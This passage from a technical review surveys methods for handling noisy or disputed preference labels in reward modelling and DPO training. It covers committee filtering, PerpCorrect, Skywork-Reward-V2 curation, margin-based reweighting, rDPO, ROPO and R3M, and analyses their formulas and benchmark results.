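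Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If each of the six independently contradicted a correct label 20% of the time, a majority would do so only 1.7% of the time. But many reward models are closely related. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li's committee includes an earlier Skywork reward model and three others that Liu and colleagues list as sharing its base model or data.

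A developer can instead train reward models on the dataset itself and mark the pairs with the lowest margins. Yeh and Li average the margins from eight such models. This avoids importing preferences from other datasets, but the models also learn from the flipped labels.

A language-model judge needs no training. In Yeh and Li's version, GPT-4o receives the two responses in random order, scores each from 1 to 10, and marks the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Judging all of HH-RLHF this way costs about $350, while the reward-model committee takes less than six hours on four H200 GPUs.

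PerpCorrect, a method that Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. The logarithm of perplexity (PPL) is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the text. Each pair receives the score

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected)

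A high score means that the model assigns the chosen response a lower likelihood than the rejected one, so the label is suspect. Unlike the implicit margin, this score averages over tokens and needs no reference model.

Before preference training, a model gives clean and flipped pairs similar scores. PerpCorrect therefore trains a surrogate model with DPO on about 50 pairs known to be labelled correctly. PerpCorrect then fits two bell curves to the surrogate's scores, one for clean pairs and one for flipped pairs, and sets a threshold where the curves cross. Over several rounds, it retrains the surrogate with the lowest-scoring pairs and reversed copies of the highest-scoring ones, which separates the curves further. Finally, it reverses the label of every pair that scores above the threshold.

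Kong and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random in Golden HH, a dialogue dataset with 12,066 training pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2-7B reached a reward accuracy of 53.2% with ordinary DPO and 94.9% after PerpCorrect. Accuracy rose with the number of clean pairs, from 81.4% with ten to 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. With 10% of labels flipped, PerpCorrect reached 97.5%, less than a percentage point above rDPO, a method that corrects the loss during training.

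Random flips are an easy test because they affect clear and ambiguous pairs equally. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, where the two curves would overlap most. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) notes that a small set of pairs can be unrepresentative even if its labels are correct. If all 50 clean pairs came from people with similar tastes, PerpCorrect could reverse accurate labels from everyone else.

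Agreement between annotators can also be used to detect wrong labels, but keeping only unanimous pairs can remove minority preferences as well as errors. If three annotators each independently pick the better response 80% of the time, they agree unanimously on 52% of pairs, and only 1.5% of the unanimous labels are wrong. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of people prefer one style and 30% prefer another, three randomly chosen annotators agree on 37% of pairs, and the minority's share of the labels falls from 30% to 7% after filtering.

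### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

Yeh and Li compared 13 methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains responses to harmful prompts. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave each model's answers. Where a detector has two numbers, the first is for dropping the marked pairs and the second for reversing them.

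| Detector or filter | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Margin from eight models trained on the data | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
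| Committee majority | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Prompt complexity | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Instruction difficulty | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

The last four rows list filters based on simple rules. The complexity and diversity filters keep 6,000 prompts by their topic tags. Instruction difficulty measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the chosen response, and the difficulty gap compares this measure between the two responses.

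Dropping pairs by majority vote was the only method that improved on the uncleaned data in all four datasets. Dropping beat reversing in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. GPT-4o also compared each model's answers to 200 test prompts with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. On that measure, dropping beat reversing in 14 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one. The measure counts ties between answers as successes, so a success rate above 50% does not by itself show that cleaning helped.

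The reward model that produced the table's scores is also related to Skywork's, according to Liu and colleagues' list, so it may favour data cleaned by related models. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. One of them, OffsetBias, is not on that list, and majority voting with dropping also ranked first on all four datasets when OffsetBias did the scoring.

To see why reversing did worse, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had marked and 50 that it had kept. Many of the marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Reversing the preference between two generic or invented answers does not fix such a pair, but dropping the pair removes the problem. Some marked labels were also correct, so reversing them created errors. In this benchmark, a wrong reversal also makes the worse response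 an example for fine-tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues also found that checking labels alone was not enough. They combined filters for prompt quality and reward order to build UltraMix from five open datasets. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and gives better results on key benchmarks.

Yeh and Li attribute the committee's advantage over GPT-4o partly to pairs with two equally bad responses. They argue that a single judge keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But six independent random votes would produce a majority against the label only 34% of the time, so under their voting rule the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority rule raised the score to 8.48 while the unanimous rule cut it to 3.27, even though the majority rule drops every pair that the unanimous rule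 drops, and more. A difference that large suggests that something besides label quality affected these runs.

The team then tested majority voting with dropping more widely. Across eight training algorithms and four datasets, it raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations, including all four with rDPO, whose loss already allows for wrong labels. Across five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method helped every model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three of the five on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

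### Curating 40 million pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a much larger cleaning effort. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models.

In the first stage, annotators used search engines and language models to check labels, but made the final decisions themselves. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Language models then labelled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in each prompt. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human labels, and searched the pool for pairs like those the model got wrong. The team repeated this process eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

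The second stage was automatic. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-checked labels. A pair passed the final check if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A version that also trained on reversed pairs from the discarded 14 million reached 88.6. In an experiment with an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the previous best model. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model.

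The team also asked people to check samples of the labels that different filters had kept or reversed.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

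These figures help explain when reversing labels works. If 60% of reversals are right, reversing 100 pairs leaves 40 wrong labels where there were 60, and dropping the pairs may well be better. If 92% are right, only eight wrong labels remain. Combining the two older models did not help, as expected of models that share training data.

Training results followed the same pattern. After eight rounds with human guidance, filtering gave an average score of 79.0, and adding reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. When filtering was fully automatic, the average was 74.2 without reversed pairs and 74.5 with them, though adding them lowered the score at seven of the nine checkpoints.

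The benefit of sending pairs back for annotation also depends on how the annotators work. In a separate experiment, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Relabelling by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Giving them a description of the task and the qualities to look for raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, which included search and language models, raised it to 74.2.

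### When the detector removes correct labels

A detector built from existing reward models marks pairs whose labels contradict those models, whether the label or the models are wrong. In the example of 1,000 pairs, suppose 100 of the 800 clean pairs come from a group whose tastes the reward models have not learned. The detector marks 50 of these and 30 of the other 700, so the totals in the table stay the same. Dropping the marked pairs halves the group's data. Reversing their labels leaves 50 pairs for the group's preference and 50 against it, which cancels the preference. Neither effect would be visible in the overall error rate.

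Removing conflicting labels can produce a better single reward model while leaving some people's preferences out of it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators' choices even when they predict the majority's well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences. Their annotators followed set criteria for each pair, prioritised objective and uncontroversial cases, and discarded pairs they could not decide. The team also found that mixing opposite preferences made reward models rely on superficial features such as formatting.

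Better results after cleaning do not prove that the removed labels were mistakes. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared automatic scores with human labels on about 5,200 pairs and found that they agreed on 68%. On the disputed pairs, training on the automatic labels gave better performance. The human labels may have been wrong, or the evaluation may have rewarded the same qualities as the automatic scorer. Similarly, Yeh and Li's benchmark lacks verified labels, so it cannot measure how many flipped labels a detector catches or how many correct pairs it removes. Relabelling a sample of marked pairs would give an estimate, if the annotators include people from the groups the model will serve.

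*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite rule. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps a pair from that minority only if a general reward model disagrees with the label. About a third to a half of the data remains. This rule requires knowing which group each label came from. Without that information, the 240 marked pairs kept in the example would include 160 flipped labels along with 50 pairs from the under-represented group.

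## Using margins to reweight pairs during training

In data cleaning, a developer makes one decision about each pair before training begins. The developer can instead keep the pair and change how much it influences the model, usually by adding a number to its margin or multiplying the margin. DPO already gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label. Some methods strengthen this tendency by shifting weight toward contested pairs, whose margins are near zero or negative. Others shift weight toward clear pairs, whose margins strongly favour the label.

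### Adding a target margin

A target margin δ changes the loss on a pair from φ(m) to φ(m − δ) and the gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(δ − m).

| Implicit margin m | Weight, δ = −1 | Weight, δ = 0 | Weight, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

At m = 1, raising the target from 0 to 2 lifts the weight from 0.27 to 0.73. At m = −2, the same change adds only 0.10, because the weight can't exceed 1. Target margins therefore mostly affect pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The word "target" is slightly misleading, since a pair that reaches its target still has a weight of 0.5, so training keeps pushing its margin up.

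Giving every pair the same target makes the weights more equal. With δ = 2, a pair at m = −2 has less than four times the weight of one at m = 3, compared with almost nineteen times in ordinary DPO. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, uses the same target for every pair. It also drops the reference model and defines a response's reward as β times its average log-probability per token.

The right constant for the target margin is hard to guess. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on pairs of similar responses and on pairs of very different ones. Lowering the target from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% with the similar pairs, but with the different pairs the win rate was nearly the same at both targets (31.5% and 30.2%). The paper attributes this contrast to the data, but it also used a different scale β for each kind, 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for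 the different ones. A target of 6 requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 20 times as probable as the rejected one's when β is 2, but only 1.8 times when β is 10. The change in β could therefore explain much of the contrast.

### Strength ratings and reward gaps

The target can also vary from pair to pair. For the reward model behind Llama 2 (2023), Meta asked annotators whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and subtracted a larger margin for stronger ratings. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 (2024) because its benefit diminished as the dataset grew. This may be because a large dataset already shows how strong a preference is through how consistently similar responses win.

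A strength rating comes from the person who made the choice, so someone with an unusual but strong preference still produces a large margin. But if that person selects the wrong response by accident, the rating amplifies the mistake.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, take the target from numerical scores instead. If g is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, their usual target is δ = log g. The gradient weight then simplifies to

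σ(log g − m) = g / (g + exp(m))

At the start of training, when m = 0, a gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.33, a gap of 1 gives 0.50 and a gap of 3 gives 0.75. The method thus gives clearer pairs more weight, and it gives pairs with a gap below 1 less weight than DPO does.

The offset helped most when there was little data. In a test on reducing toxic text, DPO barely helped a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut toxicity almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the gap was smaller. For summaries, Amini and colleagues used human quality scores on a seven-point scale to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The offset version won 48% to 62% of comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Each percentage comes from only 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

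In these experiments, the scores also determine which response counts as chosen. A scorer that favours the worse response by 3 points mislabels the pair and raises its initial weight from 0.50 to 0.75. The increase is smaller if the model later learns to contradict the label. At m = −2, for example, the weight is 0.96 instead of 0.88. If the gap is too small, the model learns too little from a useful pair, because a gap of 0.1 gives an initial weight of only 0.09.

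### Targets that adapt during training

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets each pair's target margin from the model's current margins. The method, γ-PO, fixes the average target at δ₀ and sets the individual targets to minimise the average loss plus a penalty, of strength τ, for unequal targets. Raising the target adds less loss to a clear pair than to a contested one, so clear pairs receive larger targets.

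This shifts weight toward clear pairs, but only partly. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

σ(δᵢ − mᵢ) = c − (τ/δ₀) · log(δᵢ/δ₀)

where c is the same for every pair. The left side is the pair's gradient weight, and it falls as the target δᵢ rises. Clear pairs therefore still have less weight than contested ones, although the difference is smaller than with a constant target. Targets also can't become negative. With δ₀ = 0.5, a pair at m = −2 has a weight of 0.92 under SimPO, and γ-PO can reduce it to 0.88 at most.

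Adding γ-PO to SimPO improved the average of three win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The average rose from 44.1% to 47.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 26.9% to 29.0% for Mistral-7B, from 63.6% to 66.6% for Gemma-2-9B and from 40.2% to 46.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Training took about 0.5% longer.

Sun and colleagues present γ-PO as a defence against noisy labels, but their test with flipped labels gives little support for this. On Mistral, γ-PO's lead over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. If the gains came mainly from giving wrong labels less weight, the lead should have grown as errors became more common. A likely reason it didn't is that the formula leaves flipped pairs with strongly negative margins almost all their weight.

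Because the targets come from the model, its mistakes can feed back into training. If the model misranks a correctly labeled pair, that pair gets a smaller target, although the limit on negative targets keeps this effect small. *RePO* (2025) avoids this feedback by using one target for all pairs and changing it on a schedule, and finds that lowering the target late in training reduces overfitting.

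### Multiplying the margin

Dividing the implicit margin by β gives h, the difference between the two responses' log-probability gains. The gradient of the loss with respect to h has magnitude βσ(−βh), so β changes the relative weights of the pairs as well as their overall scale.

| Log-probability difference h | Pull, β = 0.1 | Pull, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
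| −10 | 0.073 | 0.286 |

Tripling β almost quadruples the gradient from the contested pair (h = −10) and halves the gradient from the clear pair (h = 10).

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best β depends on the data. They trained Pythia models on HH-RLHF and on a version in which a small model's answers replaced the rejected responses, which made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart. On the original data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the altered data, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%, according to figures that Fan and colleagues reproduce.

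β-DPO therefore adjusts β for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(average margin in the batch − M₀)]

Here M₀ is a running average of margins from earlier batches and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 1 above M₀ gets a β of 0.15. The higher β moves weight from clear pairs to contested ones within that batch.

A separate filter weights pairs by a bell curve centred on a margin of M₀. It gives less weight to very clear pairs, from which the model has little left to learn, and to pairs whose labels are strongly contradicted, whether they are mislabelled or reflect minority preferences.

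Averaging limits the effect of an incorrect margin. In a batch of 64, an error of 10 in one margin moves the average by 0.16 and, with the same α, changes β by about 8%. Setting β separately for each pair removes this protection, and Wu and colleagues warn that it can make training unstable. They report improvements of more than 10% with the batch version on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Sun and colleagues' later tests, β-DPO outperformed DPO by 0.4 to 2.2 points across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

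*SP²DPO* (2026) returns to a separate β for each pair but uses a language model to help set it before training, based on how informative the pair's content is. The trained model's errors can't affect these values, but any mistake in the initial analysis lasts throughout training.

### Deriving a scale for each pair

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, derive a scale for each pair from a small DRO problem. The ambiguity set covers only two outcomes within one pair, not the whole dataset. Let g be the learned reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss assigns a probability q to a cost of −g and the remaining 1 − q to a cost of zero, then takes the worst case:

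loss = max over q of [−qg − τ₀D(q)], subject to D(q) ≤ ρ₀

D(q) = log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

D(q) measures how far q is from one half, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split. The constant τ₀ controls how strongly the loss penalises this divergence, and ρ₀ limits how large it may become. With τ₀ = 1 and no limit ρ₀, this is the ordinary logistic loss apart from a constant.

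A standard way to handle the limit is to add a further penalty λ for distance, which makes the total penalty τ = τ₀ + λ. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

−g − τ log[q/(1 − q)] = 0, so q = σ(−g/τ)

Substituting this value of q back into the problem leaves only τ to choose:

loss = min over τ ≥ τ₀ of [τ log(1 + exp(−g/τ)) + (ρ₀ − log 2)τ]

Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero then gives

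−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) = log 2 − ρ₀

The left side is the entropy of q, and it depends only on |g|/τ. At the optimum, that ratio must equal the same constant c for every pair, so τ = |g|/c. Hong and colleagues restrict τ to between τ₀ and τ_max and find it with a few Newton steps.

The pair's gradient weight is q. Within the permitted range of τ, it takes only two values: σ(−c) when the model agrees with the label and σ(c) when it disagrees. The table uses ρ₀ = 0.368, which gives c = 2.2, with τ between 0.1 and 5.

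| Reward gap g | Ordinary weight | Scale τ | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0003 | 3.64 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.82 | 0.90 |

Among correctly ranked pairs, adaptive scaling moves weight toward the clearest ones, so their reward gaps keep growing. β-DPO does the reverse, because a larger β makes the weight of clear pairs vanish sooner. But adaptive scaling offers little protection against wrong labels. If a pair's label is flipped and the model favors the other response by a reward gap of 1, adaptive scaling raises the pair's weight from 0.73 to 0.90.

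Errors in preference strength can also have large effects. Hong and colleagues show that if a pair's true preference probability p were known, the best reward gap would be τ log[p/(1 − p)], with τ at either the lowest or highest value in its range. With the values in the table, τ switches from lowest to highest at p = 90%, so a preference of 89% produces a reward gap of 0.2, while one of 91% produces a gap of 11.6. Ordinary training gives gaps of 2.1 and 2.3. In practice, this jump should be smaller because pairs share the model's parameters.

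The researchers wanted a more flexible reward function, an aim they describe as separate from distributional robustness. They report better results than ordinary preference training on simulated robot control and, with the method added to DPO, on text generation with Llama-2-7B. Choosing a model by its accuracy on preference labels also led to better policies, which reduces the need for expensive judging.

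### Limiting the weight of clear pairs

Fan and colleagues designed ξ-DPO to replace SimPO's two settings, β and the target margin, with a single threshold ξ. If a is a response's average log-probability per token, the method computes a ratio margin:

R = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / |a_chosen + a_rejected|

R always lies between −1 and 1. For example, averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give R = 0.2. Below the threshold, the loss is (ξ − R)², so its gradient with respect to the difference between the two averages is proportional to (ξ − R) divided by the denominator of R. Above the threshold, the loss shrinks this gradient almost to zero.

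The method therefore moves weight toward contested pairs, and does so more strongly when the threshold ξ is lower. If their denominators are equal, a pair at R = −0.2 has 3.7 times the weight of one at R = 0.2 with ξ = 0.35, but only 1.6 times with ξ = 0.90. Without the reduction above the threshold, the squared loss would pull clear pairs back toward ξ. Removing that reduction lowered Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.5% to 21.7%.

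Fan and colleagues compute R for every pair before training and take ξ from the upper end of the distribution. They use the 95th percentile for "low-gap" data, labelled by a strong reward model, and the 99.9th for "high-gap" data, labelled by a weaker one. They reason that a strong reward model can reliably rank similar responses, so forcing them far apart would distort the model being trained. On high-gap data, a low threshold would end learning too early and remove clear pairs that help counter wrongly ordered ones.

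The wrong threshold can greatly reduce performance. Setting it at the 99.9th percentile on low-gap data cut Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2% and produced repetitive text. Setting it at the 95th percentile on high-gap data reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%.

But the measured gaps do not show which threshold a dataset needs. The two Llama-3 datasets have nearly identical distributions of R, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 for the high-gap data and 0.35 for the low-gap data. Mistral's high-gap data has a 95th percentile of only 0.23. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing how good the reward model was, and the difference that matters between the datasets may be how reliable their labels are.

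The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. AlphaDPO is a version of SimPO that adapts each pair's target using the current model and a reference model.

| Model and data | ξ | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, high-gap | 0.90 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B, high-gap | 0.45 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, low-gap | 0.35 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
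| Gemma-2-9B, low-gap | 0.28 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO in all four settings and AlphaDPO in three. The advantage nearly disappeared on a task with checkable answers, writing database queries, where ξ-DPO's queries returned the right result 69.0% of the time and SimPO's 68.7%.

Flipped labels are likely to be particularly harmful under this rule. If the model correctly favours the response labelled as rejected, R is negative and the pair gets more weight than one the model ranks in agreement with its label. The same emphasis would help a model learn an accurate but under-represented preference.

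### Weighting tokens instead of pairs

A rejected response can contain correct sentences, and a chosen one can contain mistakes. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, therefore give separate weights to the tokens within a pair. At position t, the method compares the chosen response's token with the rejected response's token. It ranks each token's probability against all the tokens in the batch, which gives percentile ranks F_chosen and F_rejected between 0 and 1. The weight is

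w_t = γ · exp[−ρ(F_rejected − F_chosen)]

Here γ and ρ are constants, unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters. The weight multiplies that position's contribution to the implicit margin. It is largest where the model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen token than to the rejected one, so PORT gives more weight to clear positions than to contested ones. One figure caption in the paper gives the exponent the opposite sign, but the version above matches the paper's theory.

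In that theory, a token should get less weight when its label is probably flipped and its gradient is large. Both quantities are hard to obtain during training, so PORT uses the difference in ranks as a substitute. Across 8,752 tokens, that difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the product of gradient size and simulated flip probability, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Matching tokens by position is also crude, because the twentieth tokens of two different answers may be unrelated.

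Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and trained Llama-2-7B on the result. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model on 100 safety prompts.

| Labels flipped | DPO | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 60.9 | 65.9 |

PORT's lead over β-DPO grew from 1.8 to 5.0 points as label errors increased, as expected of a method that resists them. With only 100 prompts, however, these differences are uncertain. When 30% of labels were flipped in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, PORT reached 67.6% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 63.2% for β-DPO and 56.8% for DPO. For Qwen3-4B, it reached 53.6%, just below the 53.8% of SamS, a method that selects pairs during training.

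The safety scores need particular caution. When 30% of the training labels were flipped, a classifier judged 55% of PORT's answers safe, compared with 42% of DPO's. One answer it judged safe ignored a question about pushing a sister into a river and rambled about Mother's Day instead.

The source of PORT's improvement is also unclear. With the chosen settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. PORT therefore never reduces a token's contribution below what it is in DPO, and it acts partly like a larger β. In a search over settings, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the validation margin at ρ = 0.3, while changing ρ had a much smaller effect. A comparison with DPO at β = 0.15 would help show whether the improvement comes from weighting tokens differently or from the effectively larger β.

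The narrow range of weights also limits the harm when the model's probabilities are misleading. Correct wording gets less weight if it is unfamiliar, but the largest weight is only 1.8 times the smallest. The ranks become less reliable in small batches. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the win rate fell from 44.3% with 16 pairs per batch to 39.1% with one.

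## Correcting for wrong labels during training

A developer can derive the loss from an assumption about how labels go wrong, rather than reweighting pairs by their margins alone. The simplest methods assume that each label was flipped at random with the same probability ε. Others estimate how much to trust each label and revise that estimate as the model learns, which cleaning the data before training cannot do.

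### One flip rate for every pair

Swapping the two responses in a pair changes its implicit margin from m to −m, and this changes the loss by exactly m:

φ(−m) = log(1 + exp(m)) = φ(m) + m

Conservative DPO, or label smoothing, trains on a blend of the recorded label and its reverse:

(1 − ε)φ(m) + εφ(−m) = φ(m) + εm

The added term penalises large margins. The pair's gradient weight becomes σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε). This margin is 2.2 for a flip rate ε of 10%, 1.4 for 20% and 0.8 for 30%. Training pushes larger margins back down towards it.

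Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that this loss is biased and propose rDPO, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)φ(m) − εφ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = φ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Here the extra term rewards large margins, and the gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The loss averaged over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Let m be the margin of a pair under its correct label, and let c = ε/(1 − 2ε). With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and the loss is φ(m) − cm. With probability ε it is wrong and the loss is φ(−m) + cm, which equals φ(m) + m + cm. The average is φ(m) + εm − (1 − 2ε)cm, and the last two terms cancel.

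The two corrections have opposite signs because random flips do harm in two ways. Over many similar pairs, flips make preferences look weaker than they are, and rDPO enlarges the margins to compensate. In a single pair, a flip gives the model a wrong label to memorise, and conservative DPO limits how confidently the model can fit it. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate reduces a 90% preference to 74%. Given enough data, DPO learns the 74%, rDPO recovers the 90%, and conservative DPO learns 64% because it has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the labels.

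Removing the bias makes the loss noisier. With ε = 0.2 and m = 3, a correctly labelled pair has a loss of −0.95 and a flipped one 4.05, although the average over label flips is the clean loss of 0.05. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

rDPO also needs the right value of ε, which developers usually have to tune. If a response wins a share q of recorded comparisons, the rDPO loss is lowest when the model's preference probability is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 74% and ε wrongly set to 0.3, the formula gives 110%, so no margin is large enough and training keeps raising it. The same thing happens when a model can fit each pair separately, since a single label amounts to q = 100%. The result then depends on when training stops. Im and Li, in *How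 Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training with a finite number of steps for this reason, and describe how generalisation decays as the noise rate rises.

Tests of rDPO give mixed results. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. The task suits rDPO because one simple rule covers every pair and the errors can average out. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and found a much smaller benefit. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO won 83.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 82.7% for DPO and 58.9% for conservative DPO. With no added flips, rDPO trailed DPO by 3.6 points.

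A third option is to minimise the negative logarithm of the exact probability of the recorded label, (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). With enough data, this also recovers the 90% preference, but the gradient weights are very different. The table uses ε = 0.2.

| Implicit margin m | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
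| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

Conservative DPO and rDPO shift every weight by the same amount, so pairs whose labels are very unlikely under the model still have the largest weights. The exact likelihood discounts these pairs because such a label is better explained by a flip, which means the pair provides little evidence about what people prefer.

### Discounting contradicted pairs

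ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, builds a similar discount into the loss without a flip rate:

loss = [4α/(1 + α)²] · [φ(m) + ασ(−m)]

weight = [4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−m) · [1 + ασ(m)]

The DPO term, φ(m), grows without limit as m falls. The added term, σ(−m), never exceeds 1, so its gradient approaches zero when the model strongly contradicts the label. The constant in front makes the largest possible weight 1.

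Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a separate shift δ to each pair's margin to account for a label that the rewards can't explain, and charges λ|δ| for it. The loss on a pair is φ(m + δ) + λ|δ|, and the best shift has a closed form:

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}

Whenever the shift is positive, m + δ equals log(1/λ − 1) and the gradient weight is exactly λ. The weight is therefore the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. R3M stops a contradicted pair's weight from rising above λ, but unlike ROPO it never lowers the weight below that cap. The table uses α = 14, the value in ROPO's main experiments, and an illustrative λ of 0.6.

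| Implicit margin m | DPO | ROPO | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
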